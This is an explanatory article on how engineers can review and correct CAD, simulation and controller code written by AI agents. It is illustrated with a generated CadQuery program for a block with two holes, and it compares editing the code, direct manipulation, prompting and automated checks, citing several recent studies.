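# Letting expert users edit AI-generated engineering code

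## How an AI agent writes an engineering model as code

Engineers use computer-aided design (CAD) software to describe the shape of a part before it is made. Most use a graphical package such as SolidWorks or CATIA, where they draw an outline, pull it into a solid and cut the holes. A short text program can also build the same part when it runs, and AI agents now write such programs. An agent is a language model that repeatedly writes files, runs tools and revises its work based on the results. Agents write simulation scripts, controller code and ordinary software in the same way. This raises the question of how a person who knows the engineering should inspect and correct a model that an agent wrote.

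An expert user knows the field well enough to judge the result, whether or not they program for a living. The term includes both a mechanical engineer who has never written Python and a control engineer who writes it every day. The result is an engineering artefact, something engineers produce and rely on, such as a part model, a simulation or the program that controls a motor.

### Parts, simulations and controllers as programs

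A CAD program is a script that builds a three-dimensional part. Two common tools for writing one are CadQuery, an open-source Python library, and OpenSCAD, which has its own language. *IndustryForge-27B* (2026), a paper on an AI model for industrial CAD, explains that a statement in code replaces the "extrude" button, which pulls a flat outline into a solid.

Much of the benefit comes from naming the numbers. In *CadQuery Documentation*, Cowden (2026) builds a mounting block for a bearing with a script that opens by setting parameters, which are named values such as `height = 60.0`, `width = 80.0` and `padding = 12.0`, all in millimetres. To place the four screw holes, the script draws a helper rectangle 12 mm smaller than the block in each direction and puts a hole at each of its corners, instead of listing coordinates. Every hole is then 6 mm from the block's nearest edges. If someone changes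 the width to 100 and runs the script again, the holes move outward and still sit 6 mm from the edges.

Graphical packages can also pass a change to an early dimension on to whatever depends on it, because they store the history of modelling steps and the dependencies between them (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026, *Parametric CAD Bench v3*). A model written as code holds the same kind of information in plain text, which suits a language model and which a person can open in any editor.

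A mesh does not keep a model's parameters. The Library of Congress's *STL (STereoLithography) File Format Family* defines STL, the usual format for 3D printing, as a description of an object's surface by a mesh of triangles. For each triangle, the file lists three corner points and the direction the triangle faces. A round hole becomes a ring of narrow flat strips, and the file does not contain its diameter. To widen the hole by a millimetre, someone would have to move all the points around it or go back to whatever produced the mesh. CadQuery's *Importing and Exporting Files* lists twelve export formats, including STL, and none of them keeps the parameters, which are only in the Python program. Even STEP, the usual format for passing parts between CAD packages, loses them, although it keeps true curved surfaces instead of triangles.

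Text also makes changes easy to see. A diff records what changed between two versions of a program, usually line by line. If an engineer enlarges the bearing hole from 22 to 24 mm, the diff shows the old line removed and the new one added. Meshes of the block before and after the change would differ in a long list of coordinates, and nobody could tell from it what the engineer intended. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that a narrow coding agent with tests and a diff may be easier to verify than a stronger model that works through the pixels on a screen.

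Simulations and controllers are more familiar as code. A typical simulation script sets the starting conditions, then repeatedly applies the system's equations over a small time step. A controller program reads a sensor, works out a correction and sends it to a motor or valve, perhaps hundreds of times a second.

Block diagrams can also be written as code. In Simulink, a graphical environment used heavily in the car, aircraft and energy industries, engineers draw a system as boxes connected by lines. *SimuAgent* (Liang and Zhao, 2026) converts these drawings into a Python dictionary, a structured list of names and values. The dictionary records the blocks, their key parameters and which output feeds which input, but omits the positions and styling of the boxes. The strength of a controller's response is therefore a parameter, like the diameter of a hole in a mechanical part. One diagram in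 the paper took about 43,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) in Simulink's own XML text, and about 2,700 as a dictionary. The agent creates or edits the dictionary, checks the wiring, signal types and parameter ranges in Python, and then passes the model to Simulink for a full simulation.

### The Honda system, step by step

Ocker, Menzel and colleagues at Honda Research Institute Europe described an early and fairly complete system of this kind in *From Idea to CAD* (March 2025). They modelled their software on an engineering team, with three agents acting as a requirements engineer, a CAD engineer and a quality assurance engineer. By default, all three ran on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that reads images as well as text.

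The user starts with a sketch, a written description or both. One test part was a plastic block, for which the user provided a hand-drawn sketch and a written description. The description gave a length and width of 10 cm, a height of 2 cm, and two through-holes 2 cm in diameter, in opposite corners and 2 cm from the closest edge.

The requirements agent reads this material and looks for missing details that the CAD engineer would need, mainly dimensions and positions. It asks the user about them, the software adds the answers to the description, and the agent reads everything again. These steps repeat until the agent finds no more ambiguities. Users can stop the process early by telling the model to make reasonable assumptions. That saves effort, but Ocker and colleagues warn that it may take the result further from what the user had in mind.

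The CAD agent then writes a rough plan, a numbered list of modelling steps, and after that a CadQuery program. The software checks whether the program is executable, then runs it. If the check or the run fails, the software sends the error message back to the agent, which revises the code. A successful run saves an STL file to disk.

The software then renders the STL file in seven views: top, bottom, left, right, front, back and one at an angle. The checking agent compares these pictures with the specification, which consists of the user's description and sketch and the answers to the questions. It is instructed to report the two most relevant discrepancies and suggest a concrete fix for each, such as turning a cylinder by 90 degrees. The CAD agent receives the suggestions, searches CadQuery's documentation for mistakes in its use of the library, and rewrites the program. Because the pictures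 carried no dimensions, the checking agent would struggle to catch a hole of 1.9 cm in place of 2 cm. Ocker and colleagues propose adding dimensions to the pictures.

Once the checking agent finds no problems, the user sees the model. The user can accept it by sending an empty reply, and the CAD agent treats any other reply as feedback and uses it to regenerate the program. For a toy car, the user first asked for the wheels to be parallel to a different plane, then pointed out that they were asymmetric, and finally asked for wheels half as wide. If the program has a parameter for wheel width, the last request requires changing only one number.

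The user never edits the code. An operator can set the system to ask for permission before it runs a program, but this guards against dangerous code and doesn't give anyone a chance to correct the part. In *CADDesigner*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) at Zhejiang University built a similar loop, run by a single agent and using six rendered views. Users can step in at any stage, for example to add a constraint or change the goal, but the agent still writes the code.

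The Honda results were encouraging but came from only five designs (a plain block, the block with holes, the toy car, a plastic cap and an angle bracket). Ocker and colleagues showed pictures of the outcomes but gave no success rate. The full team of agents did better than a single attempt by the CAD agent alone. Results still varied a good deal, the model often had trouble with the orientation of surfaces, and the system failed on more complex components. For the angle bracket, the generated code called a `.bend` operation that CadQuery does not have.

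For future work, Ocker and colleagues suggest that expert users may benefit from editing the generated code, "possibly even in an interactive way". The paper includes only one sentence on the idea, and it does not present a design for such an editor or test whether experts would do better with one.

### The program for the block with two holes

The system wrote the following program for the block in January 2025. Line numbers replace the original comments, and the file path has been shortened.

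```python
import cadquery as cq                                        # 1
block = cq.Workplane("XY").box(10, 10, 2, centered=False)    # 2
hole_positions = [(2, 8), (8, 2)]                            # 3
block = block.faces(">Z").workplane().pushPoints(hole_positions).hole(2)  # 4
result = block                                               # 5
result.export("example.stl")                                 # 6
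```

Line 1 loads the CadQuery library under the short name `cq`. Line 2 builds a box, 10 by 10 and 2 high, on the horizontal plane, which CadQuery calls XY. The setting `centered=False` puts one corner of the box at the origin, where CadQuery would otherwise put the middle. Line 3 stores the centres of the two holes as pairs of coordinates. The points (2, 8) and (8, 2) lie near opposite corners of the box, each 2 from its two nearest edges.

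Line 4 drills the two holes and reads from left to right. The expression `faces(">Z")` is a selector, which picks geometry by a rule, in this case the highest face. Then `workplane()` starts a new drawing plane on that face, `pushPoints` marks the two stored positions on it, and `hole(2)` drills a hole of diameter 2 at each. The line gives no depth, so the holes go right through the part. CadQuery's *Examples* explain that a new drawing plane keeps the old zero point, projected onto the new face. The coordinates therefore still start from the corner of the block. If the zero point had moved to the middle of the face, both holes would have been completely outside the block.

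Line 5 gives the finished part the name `result`, which the agent's instructions require, and line 6 writes the STL file.

The numbers match the description, but someone who knows what the block is for would still want to check the unit and the position of the holes. The program doesn't mention centimetres and an STL file doesn't store a unit, so printing software that reads the numbers as millimetres would make a block 1 cm wide. The program also interprets "2cm away from the closest edge" as the distance to the centre of each hole, which leaves 1 cm of material between the rim and the edge. If the user meant the distance to the rim, the centres should be at (3, 7) and (7, 3), but a picture of the block would look plausible with either placement.

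The program also has hardly any parameters. The sample code in the CAD agent's instructions used names such as `height` and `thickness`, but the agent wrote numbers instead. Each 8 in line 3 is presumably 10 minus 2, but the code doesn't include that subtraction, so lengthening the block would not move its holes.

GPT-4o is now well behind the leading models. In tests that Chen and colleagues ran up to September 2026, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 5.5, earned 84.66% of the available credit for rebuilding parts from engineering drawings. But no system earned more than 44.37% when it had to build a part from text and then build a modified version of that part. A program that runs can still be wrong. *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced a valid model on 93% of tasks, but those models' surfaces overlapped with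 the correct ones by only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Four views on correcting the program

There are four main views on what an expert should do with a program like the one for the block. The first is that the expert should edit the code, for example by changing the 2 in `hole(2)`. The second, direct manipulation, is that the expert should edit the visible result by dragging the hole to its new place on the screen, and the software should change the code to match. The third is that the expert should describe the change in words and let the agent rewrite the program, much as in the Honda system. The fourth is that automatic checks should replace reading and editing. For example, a test measures the hole, and the agent keeps working until the test passes.

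These views differ on three questions. The first is whether experts find the faults when they inspect generated code. The second is whether the expert or the agent repairs a fault better, and whether the repair lasts when the agent next writes the program. The third is what record an auditor needs of who changed what and why, and who is responsible if the part fails.

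## The view that experts should edit the code itself

The program for the block is the only complete description of the part. The pictures and the STL file are generated from it, and each omits some information. An engineer who changes `hole(2)` to `hole(2.2)` sets the diameter exactly and changes nothing else in the program. When the Honda agent regenerates the program to widen a hole, it could also move the holes or build the box differently, so the engineer has to check the whole part again.

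Code also shows assumptions that are not visible in a picture. A plot of a motor's speed looks equally convincing whether or not the simulation includes friction, but someone who reads the script can look for the friction term, though they may not notice if it is missing. Line 3 of the block program likewise shows that the agent measured "2cm away from the closest edge" to the centre of each hole.

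### Editing the block

If the user meant the distance to the rim, the engineer can correct the coordinates in line 3 within seconds, but that fixes only this block.

For example, if the engineer lengthens the block from 10 to 14 cm by changing the first number on line 2 of the original program, the hole at (8, 2) stays where it was, so it is now 6 cm from the end of the block instead of 2 cm. The program runs without an error. The hole is still 2 cm from its closest edge, which is now only the one along the side, so the part meets that requirement in the description but fails the requirement that the holes be "in opposite corners".

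The lasting repair is to replace the coordinates with the rule that produced them. With L for the length of the block, W for its width and e for the distance from the centre of a hole to the edge, the centres are (e, W − e) and (L − e, e). The program could then look like this:

```python
import cadquery as cq
L, W, H = 10, 10, 2      # length, width and height of the block, in cm
d = 2                    # diameter of the holes
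gap = 2                  # material between the rim of a hole and the edge
e = gap + d / 2          # from the centre of a hole to the edge
block = cq.Workplane("XY").box(L, W, H, centered=False)
hole_positions = [(e, W - e), (L - e, e)]
result = block.faces(">Z").workplane().pushPoints(hole_positions).hole(d)
result.export("example.stl")
```

With these values, e is 3 and the holes are at (3, 7) and (7, 3). If L becomes 14, the second hole moves to (11, 3), so it stays in its corner. If d becomes 3, both centres move inward by half a centimetre, which keeps the 2 cm of material. An engineer who prefers the other reading can write `e = gap`, which moves the holes back to (2, 8) and (8, 2).

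Deciding whether the holes should follow the corners takes knowledge of the product. If the block had to bolt onto a plate whose holes are 6 cm apart in each direction, the block's holes should stay put when it gets longer, and the original coordinates would be the better program. Engineers call this design intent, which *A Solver-Aided Hierarchical Language for LLM-Driven CAD Design* (Jones, Hähnlein and colleagues, 2025) defines as "the way that geometry should behave under change". A formula can express that behavior, but a picture can't because it shows only one state of the part.

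The unit also needs attention, because an STL file doesn't record one. The user may have to choose it when importing the file. Altair's *Length Units*, a help page for engineering software, describes a dialog that offers millimetres, centimetres, metres, inches and feet, and shows the part's overall size to help the user choose. Other formats have a default unit. CadQuery writes DXF, a format for flat drawings, in millimetres unless the script sets another unit. In *Units in exported STEP files*, a thread on the library's user forum, 0E9B061F (2024) reported that parts designed with one unit meaning one inch came out far too small, because other software treated the units in the exported STEP files as millimetres. A second user suggested a setting that the documentation describes for DXF, but had not tried it.

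The simplest way to fix the block is to write every length in millimetres. In the agent's version, that means multiplying eight separate numbers by ten, and missing one would spoil the part. The rewritten version has five numbers to change, all at the top.

The hole positions also depend on the zero point of the drawing plane on the top face. CadQuery by default carries this point over from the corner of the block, but an older edition of the CadQuery examples gives the centre of the face as the default. Under that rule, the same line would drill at (7, 13) and (13, 7), outside the block, which ends at 10. The code therefore determines the hole positions only for a given version of the library, and an engineer who knows this can fix the zero point by setting the `centerOption` argument explicitly.

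### When a selector picks the wrong face

The expression `faces(">Z")` can also select the wrong face after an edit elsewhere in the code. Suppose the engineer adds a boss, a raised cylinder that could take a screw, in the middle of the block, 2 cm across and 3 cm high. CadQuery's *Selectors Reference* defines `>Z` as the face farthest in the positive Z direction. If the line that builds the boss comes before the line that drills the holes, the selector picks the top of the boss, 5 cm above the base, instead of the top of the block. The drilling line hasn't changed, and nothing here would cause CadQuery to report an error.

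The two through-holes would still be correct, because the drilling starts 3 cm too high but goes all the way down. If the holes were instead set to a depth of 1 cm, they would run from a height of 5 cm to 4 cm, entirely in the air beside the boss, and the finished block would have no holes. Even the through-holes would be in the wrong place if the engineer had positioned the boss with the `center` command. According to the CadQuery class reference, that command moves the centre of the whole drawing plane. The next plane inherits the new zero point, and the holes again land at (7, 13) and (13, 7).

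The most robust repair is probably a tag, a name that the script gives to an earlier state of the model. If line 2 ends in `.tag("base")`, the drilling line can use `faces(">Z", tag="base")`, which selects the highest face of the plain box regardless of what was added later. The CadQuery guide to workplanes uses this method to return to a face of an original box after adding other shapes. The selector `>Z[-2]` also works for now, because it picks the second-highest face, which is the top of the block, but it will pick a different face if someone adds another raised feature of a different height. Building the boss after the holes works as long as nobody reorders the lines.

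Every CAD system that builds a part in steps has some version of this problem. Jones and colleagues give the example of a chamfer, a bevel cut along an edge. If an earlier change splits or removes that edge, the software usually relies on heuristics to place the chamfer. People who work in a graphical package seldom write such references themselves, because they click on the edge and the software records the reference. The CadQuery guide compares selectors to "your hand and mouse" in a conventional CAD system. The comparison is fair, but a selector is a rule rather than a click on one particular face, so it may match a different face after the model changes.

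One solution is to refer to geometry by the operation that created it. *LLM4CAD-Editor* (Sun and Sha, 2026) uses a small special-purpose language in which every operation has a name. A chamfer can refer to the top cap of `revolve_1`, a solid made by spinning an outline around an axis. If someone changes the angle of the spin, the face moves but keeps its name, and the chamfer moves with it. This is like having a tag on every feature in CadQuery. Jones and colleagues set a stricter rule in AIDL, their language for flat drawings. A program can refer to shapes only as they were first drawn, before any cutting or joining. It can also state relations, such as two lines having the same length, which a solver then turns into coordinates.

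Sun and Sha trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on about 32,000 examples of edits in their language. They then gave it 3,000 programs, each with one of 20 general instructions, and the edited program ran in 82.5% of cases. For Qwen3-32B without the extra training, the figure was 58.4% on 3,000 CadQuery programs. Sun and Sha credit the named features, but the comparison can't isolate their effect, because only one model had the extra training and the two sets of programs described different parts. The failures they show on a simple block also look more like mistakes in using CadQuery than limits of the library. In one, the model's code used an invisible box to select the vertical edges, but the box was too small, so the code selected nothing and caused an error. CadQuery's selector for edges parallel to an axis, `edges("|Z")`, would have found all four. In another, the code was meant to hollow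 out the block but didn't first select the face to leave open, which CadQuery's own example of hollowing a cube does with `faces("+Z")`.

Both failures could be fixed by correcting one short expression, which supports editing by hand if the editor knows the library. Sun and Sha also measured how far the trained model's programs were from the correct ones, which gives a rough idea of how much correction a person would have left to do. When an instruction named an exact dimension, the average distance was 0.18 operations, so most programs needed no further editing. When the instruction described a purpose, such as giving a base bevelled edges for easier assembly, the average was 2.9 operations. The second figure overstates the work because a purpose can have several good solutions and the measure accepts only one. The tests covered single edits to existing programs, and Sun and Sha expect more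 trouble with long programs that someone changes repeatedly.

### What makes generated code editable, and how to measure it

Editability is how far a person can change a program so that the intended things change and the rest stays correct. The rewritten block is more editable than the original because its lengths have names and its hole positions are formulas instead of already calculated values.

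*CRAFT* (Rafi, Jignasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a written request into an OpenSCAD program in several steps. An early step produces a structured plan in which a dimension can be an expression, such as a radius written as `outer_diameter/2`. A later step copies the expression into the program without calculating its value, so the radius still depends on the diameter when the engineer opens the file.

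They tested CRAFT on 468 parts from NopSCADlib, a library of mechanical components, and compared it with two OpenAI models that wrote each program in a single attempt. CRAFT's programs had an average of 13.1 parameters per part, against 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 0.1 for GPT-4o. When a value could be either calculated from other parameters or written as a number, CRAFT used a formula 66.8% of the time, GPT-5.2 47.7% and GPT-4o 3.0%. GPT-4o also wrote the program for the block with two holes, so the bare numbers in that program look typical of its output.

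In an appendix, Rafi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 different instructions or more attempts, and much of CRAFT's lead disappeared.

| How the program was written | Parameters per part | Values kept as formulas | Still renders after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 13.1 | 66.8% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.2, corrected from pictures of the part | 8.8 | 69.1% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.2, one call, different wording of the instructions | 6.0 | 57.3% | 98.9% |
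| GPT-5.2, one call, original wording | 4.2 | 47.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o, one call, original wording | 0.1 | 3.0% | 95.0% |

The third row is the most useful for a practising engineer. Rafi and colleagues planned a repair step for that version, but it never ran because every program rendered at the first attempt. The gain over the fourth row therefore comes mainly from the prompt's wording. CRAFT made 9.5 calls to the models per part and took 86 seconds, compared with one call and 10 seconds for the third-row version. Anyone who expects to edit the code can get some of the benefit by asking for named dimensions and formulas at the start.

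The last column shows the results of a test in which software changed each parameter by 10% and by 50% in both directions, reran the program, and checked that the result was a valid, non-empty shape. Nearly every edit passed, whichever system had written the program. But the test is easy to pass. In a version of the block with a named length L and the holes still at (2, 8) and (8, 2), cutting L by half gives a block 5 cm long. The second hole, centred 8 cm along, is now beyond the end of the block, so the part has one hole instead of two. The edit would still pass because the shape is valid and non-empty.

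Counting formulas has a similar limitation. It would give `e = gap` and `e = gap + d / 2` the same credit, although only one can match what the user meant by the distance to the edge. The figures from Rafi and colleagues show how many dimensions a person can reach and how often the program survives a change, but not whether the resulting part is the one the engineer wanted.

Lee, Lee and Kang (2026), in *From Static Models to Editable CAD*, set a stricter standard for editability. They reconstruct STEP files as models with parameters that a person can change, and they call a reconstruction editable only if it meets three conditions. It must reproduce the original shape at its original settings, each dimension must have the role that the designer would give it, and the shape must remain valid as the dimensions change.

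The CRAFT test lacked the second condition. Lee and colleagues sort dimensions into independent ones, which a person can change freely; fixed ones, which stay at their measured value; and dependent ones, which are calculated from other dimensions. In the rewritten block, the length L is independent and the position L − e is dependent. The diameter d might be fixed if the holes must fit a standard bolt. The same sorting applies across parts, so a slot widens when the tab that fits into it gets thicker.

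A language model proposes the roles and gives its reasons, but geometry software takes all the measurements from the STEP file. Fixed rules then turn the roles into a working model in Grasshopper, a visual programming tool in which sliders set the independent dimensions. The software moves each slider through its range. For an assembly of several parts, it ends the range at the last value where the parts still fit together.

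In 25 runs on five parts of one mechanism, every reconstruction matched the original shape closely enough to pass. In a separate experiment, a user asked for a particular dimension to be adjustable, and the system made it so in 19 of 20 runs. These samples are small, and they provide little evidence of whether the model, unprompted, would assign the roles an experienced designer would choose. The validity checks are also incomplete, since the software tries one slider at a time plus a sample of combinations. Still, the three roles give an expert a practical way to read a generated program, by asking whether each number should be free, fixed or calculated. In the original block, nearly every number has the wrong role or none.

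### How experienced developers keep control

The CAD papers measure programs and don't study the people who correct them, so the closest evidence about people comes from software development. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers work with coding agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99, between August and October 2025. All had at least three years of professional experience. The title refers to "vibe coding", accepting what an agent writes without reading it closely.

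Nine of the 13 developers reviewed every change the agent made, and all nine were working in their own field. Four of them corrected the code by hand, including one who expected to "save time in the long run" by not having to explain everything again later. The other five were also able to edit the code but preferred to tell the agent what to fix. One of them wanted to "keep everything in the chat context" so that the agent would know about the correction.

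Three others, who had taken on tasks outside their field, watched the agent's decisions and the running program but didn't necessarily read the code. One used a debugger, a tool for pausing and inspecting a program, to fix faulty code, and two refused to let the agent install extra software packages. The last of the 13 wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain an unfamiliar code base. The agent once changed a file he was editing, which is a risk for anyone who edits by hand while an agent is working.

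The survey results are similar but less detailed. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), respondents gave an average of 3.0 for how often they felt they had to change the agent's code. That is about half the time, though the question didn't separate editing by hand from asking the agent for a change. When respondents named tasks that were suitable or unsuitable for agents, two listed business logic or work that needs knowledge of the field as suitable, and 15 listed it as unsuitable. Twenty-three said agents could not be relied on to produce finished code without someone checking or changing it, and five said they could.

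These developers do more than read the code to stay in charge. Most of those building something new wrote the plan themselves or revised the agent's draft, and they handed over the work in small pieces, with a median of 1.8 steps per request. Small steps also keep each diff short enough to read. For a CAD program, an expert would ask for the box and check it before asking for the holes.

It is uncertain how far this applies to engineering models. Huang and colleagues recruited the survey respondents through software projects related to AI, so the sample leans towards enthusiasts. They also note that agents have improved since and may now need less line-by-line review. More importantly, the respondents are professional developers, who usually know both the subject and the language of the agent's program they are reviewing, whereas people working in CAD often know only one of the two.

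### Experts who do not read code

The most serious objection to editing code is that it shuts out the person best placed to judge the part if that person can't read Python. A mechanical engineer who has never programmed may know at once that 1 cm of plastic beside a hole is too little, but not see the problem in the code `[(2, 8), (8, 2)]`. This objection has a partial answer.

Reading a short CAD program asks less of an engineer than writing one. Commands such as `box`, `hole` and `extrude` have the same meaning as the buttons in a graphical package, and the CadQuery guide expects people with experience of other CAD software to be comfortable with its drawing planes. A program with its dimensions at the top asks less still. OpenSCAD can show named values in a side panel, where a person changes them without opening the code, and CRAFT writes a suggested range for each value to go with it.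 The sliders that Lee and colleagues generate do the same job, and they stop before the parts collide. (Dragging the hole itself on the screen goes a step further and belongs to a different view of how to correct a program.)

Ocker and colleagues suggest that expert users might benefit from editing the code, but this is untested for engineers who don't program, the group it would have to serve. None of these studies measured whether such engineers correct a generated part better with a panel or a program. Rafi and colleagues changed the parameters automatically, and Lee and colleagues used software to move the sliders.

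A panel also lets users change only the numbers that the program's author thought to name, not the formulas. Suppose the block has a slider for `gap`, but the agent wrote `e = gap`, which measures to the centre of the hole. The engineer wants 2 cm of material, sees only 1 cm, and corrects the part by moving the slider from 2 to 3. Later, a colleague uses another slider to widen the holes from 2 to 3 cm. The centres stay where they are, so the material shrinks to 1.5 cm. Someone has to change the formula to prevent this.

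## The view that experts should edit the visible result and let the code follow

Sliders let an engineer change a part without reading its code, but the engineer still has to work out which slider moves a particular hole. Supporters of direct manipulation would let the engineer drag the hole, type a new dimension beside it, or change a step in a list of modelling operations. *Prodirect Manipulation* (Chugh, 2016) quotes Ben Shneiderman's 1983 definition of such interfaces, in which users perform "rapid, reversible, incremental actions" on a visible object instead of typing commands.

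The argument starts from the idea that engineers who see a misplaced hole think of moving it, not of changing its coordinates. Turning that movement into new coordinates is hard even for people who program. For *Introducing Bidirectional Programming in Constructive Solid Geometry-Based CAD* (2023), Gonzalez, Kieken and colleagues interviewed ten OpenSCAD users with over three years of programming experience. The researchers pointed to a piece of a model on the screen, usually one the participant had brought, and asked which line of code had made it. Nobody could find the line quickly without studying the code. Participants often guessed wrong, and many checked a guess by changing a number and running the program again. Parts that the code had both moved and rotated were especially confusing, because the directions on the screen no longer matched the directions in the code.

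A single intended change can also involve many parameters. *Differentiable 3D CAD Programs for Bidirectional Editing* (Cascaval, Shalah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who wants to make a camera mount thicker all over. Changing one thickness parameter leaves the base and the legs with different thicknesses, so several parameters have to change together.

Some of the OpenSCAD users had chosen code over the mouse because it suited the way they think. One found ordinary CAD programs hard to use "because I am not an artist".

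### How a drag changes the program

The mechanism comes from Sketch-n-Sketch, a 2D drawing editor developed at the University of Chicago. The user writes a program that produces a drawing, then drags the shapes in it. *Programmatic and Direct Manipulation, Together at Last* (Chugh, Hempel and colleagues, 2016) explains that as the program runs, the software keeps a trace of the constants and arithmetic that produced each number in the drawing.

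Their example is a row of boxes. The first box is at `x0 = 50` and the spacing is `sep = 30`, so the trace for the third box is 110 = x0 + 2 × sep. If the user drags that box to 155, the software replaces the 110 and looks for constants that make the equation true again:

155 = x0 + 2 × sep

Changing x0 to 95 solves the equation and shifts the whole row, while changing sep to 52.5 solves it and spreads the boxes out. The 2 comes from counting 0, 1, 2, so starting the count at 1.5 or counting in steps of 1.75 would also work. Either of these would also change the number of boxes, which someone dragging a box is unlikely to want.

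To keep up with the mouse, the software changes only numbers already in the program and leaves the program's structure alone. It treats the value the user dragged as a requirement and changes the values the user didn't touch only if it has to.

A later version of Sketch-n-Sketch, described in *Bidirectional Evaluation with Direct Manipulation* (Mayer, Kunčak and Chugh, 2018), does not use stored traces. It starts from the edited output and works backwards through the program's steps to find a code change that would produce that output. It handles text and lists as well as numbers. On the paper's ten example documents, it typically found a change within two seconds.

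### Dragging a hole in the block

The Honda agent's program for the block puts the second hole at the literal position (8, 2). If the engineer drags the hole to x = 7, the only solution is to replace the 8 with a 7, which moves the hole and leaves everything else where it was.

The version with named dimensions is harder to drag because its numbers depend on each other. Take the variant in which e, the distance from the centre of a hole to the edge, is 2. The second hole is at (L − e, e), so its x is

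L − e = 10 − 2 = 8

After a drag to 7, the software has to solve 7 = L − e. It can set L to 9, which makes the block a centimetre shorter, or set e to 3, which moves both holes, to (3, 7) and (7, 3). Changing e also shifts the dragged hole sideways, from y = 2 to y = 3, because both of its coordinates use e.

If the engineer dragged the hole to leave more plastic between it and the edge, only e = 3 does that. Setting L = 9 also puts the hole where the engineer wanted it, but it moves the end of the block too, so there is still only 1 cm of plastic between them.

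The corrected formula, `e = gap + d / 2`, allows more solutions. The hole now starts at x = 7, and a drag to 6 could set L to 9, gap to 3 or d to 4. Setting d to 4 would double the diameter of both holes to move one of them. A tracing editor could also change the 2 in `d / 2` to 1, which would put the hole at 6, but the formula would no longer calculate a radius.

The engineer may also want to move this hole and nothing else. No values of L and e can do that, so the program needs a new expression, such as `L - e - 1`. Some graphical packages handle a drag by adding another operation to the end of the part's history, which Cascaval and colleagues warn can break a symmetry and complicate later changes. Gonzalez and colleagues' modified OpenSCAD adds a `translate` command or adjusts an existing one. But if the existing command depends on variables, as it would with `L - e`, the prototype doesn't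 respond to the drag, a limitation that Carleton University acknowledges on the project's page.

### Settling what the user meant

The 2016 version of Sketch-n-Sketch automatically sets which constant each shape controls before the user drags anything, so dragging the first box changes x0 and dragging the second changes sep. Drags take effect immediately, and a user who gets the wrong effect can try another shape. Setting this without telling the user is riskier for a part that someone will manufacture, because the engineer is watching the hole and may not notice that the block is now 9 cm long.

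In Sketch-n-Sketch, users can narrow the choice by freezing a number that must not change, which they do by putting an exclamation mark after it. If the block has to fill a 10 cm slot, the engineer freezes L and only e can change. The software freezes the numbers in its own library by default, which rules out the odd solutions that change how the boxes are counted. Users can also give a number a range, which adds a slider to the drawing. This helps with values that have no natural handle to drag, such as the number of boxes.

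Freezing would matter even more in a simulation. If an engineer could drag down the peak of a motor's speed curve, the software might match the new curve by increasing the friction instead of weakening the controller's response. The engineer should freeze the friction, which is a measured property of the motor, but can leave the controller setting free because it is a design choice.

Another remedy is to show the possible repairs before changing anything. Mayer and colleagues illustrate this with a table of American states and their capitals. When the user types "Phoenix, AZ" into the row for Arizona, the software finds two repairs, one that adds Phoenix to Arizona's data and one that adds it to the separator text that every row shares. As the user points to each option in a menu, the editor previews the changed code and table, and the second option shows Phoenix in every row. For the block,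 a similar preview would show a 9 cm block as one option and a 10 cm block with both holes moved as the other.

Cascaval and colleagues generate a gallery of options in three dimensions. Each option follows the drag as closely as possible while keeping something else steady, such as the other parameters, the positions of nearby points or the volume. The user can also fix points in place. Fixing the far end of the block would force the software to change e.

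A few people with extensive CAD experience tried the system informally for an hour and a half on three models. All of them found it much easier to create variants with it than with CAD tools or code. However, they had trouble predicting how a model would respond to a drag, and when the program made an edit impossible, they usually couldn't tell why. They rarely considered more than two of the options. Exploring variants is also more forgiving than correcting a fault, because any attractive variant will do, while a fault usually has one right correction.

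When a user selects a part, the OpenSCAD prototype outlines it in green and outlines everything else the same code produced in pink, so the user can see what else an edit will affect. Gonzalez's participants wanted precise, predictable changes, so the team plans to let users choose which variables a drag can alter.

### One language for mouse actions and prompts

An AI agent that rewrites the program freely can remove the structure that the mouse controls depend on. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (Ziegler, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the mouse and the language model produce the same kind of edit.

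The work builds on cartokit, an editor in which users make interactive maps with the mouse while the software writes a JavaScript program. Each click or slider movement produces a structured edit in a small language, such as "colour this layer by this column of data". The program is a starting point plus a sequence of these edits. In the new version, users can also type a request, which GPT-5 translates into edits in the same language.

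A similar editor for the block might have an entry "set gap to 3". The engineer could create this entry by dragging a hole or by asking for another centimetre of material at the edges, and the software would process it identically in both cases.

A language model writes one token at a time, and constrained decoding blocks any token that could not be part of a valid entry. In cartokit, a colour must be a proper six-character code, and an edit can refer only to layers and columns that exist. A similar restriction would have stopped the Honda agent from calling `.bend`, which CadQuery doesn't have. A model could still choose the wrong column from those that exist.

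Each entry then goes to two functions, one that updates the program and one that updates the map. The developers prove for every type of entry that the two results match, so the map on the screen is always the one the program would draw. The software ensures this without rerunning the whole program, which would be useful in CAD and simulation, where a full run can be slow. Edits from prompts go into the same history as mouse edits, and the user can undo them one at a time. Adding all this to cartokit took 780 lines of code, on top of about 13,000.

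The proof shows that the program matches the picture, but not that either one matches what the user intended. For example, a block with the wrong gap would still match its picture.

### An experiment with 18 map makers

Ziegler and colleagues tested the combined editor with 18 people who work with map data, 12 of them data journalists. Half were experienced JavaScript programmers. The other half had little or no JavaScript experience, although many were expert cartographers. Each participant used three tools in varying order: cartokit with both mouse and prompts, cartokit with the mouse only, and the web version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running GPT-5.

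Participants had up to 30 minutes with each tool to reproduce a map from *The Washington Post*. A reproduction counted as finished only if the program ran and drew a map that met a fixed list of criteria, which participants didn't see. They then had ten minutes to make any map they liked from two datasets. After each task they rated their workload from 0 to 20, and the last column gives the average ratings for the reproduction task.

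| Tool | Finished the newspaper map | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| cartokit, mouse and prompts | 18 of 18 (100%) | 7 min 11 s | 4.9 |
| cartokit, mouse only | 18 of 18 (100%) | 5 min 17 s | 4.3 |
| GitHub Copilot, prompts only | 9 of 18 (50%) | over 30 min | 10.0 |

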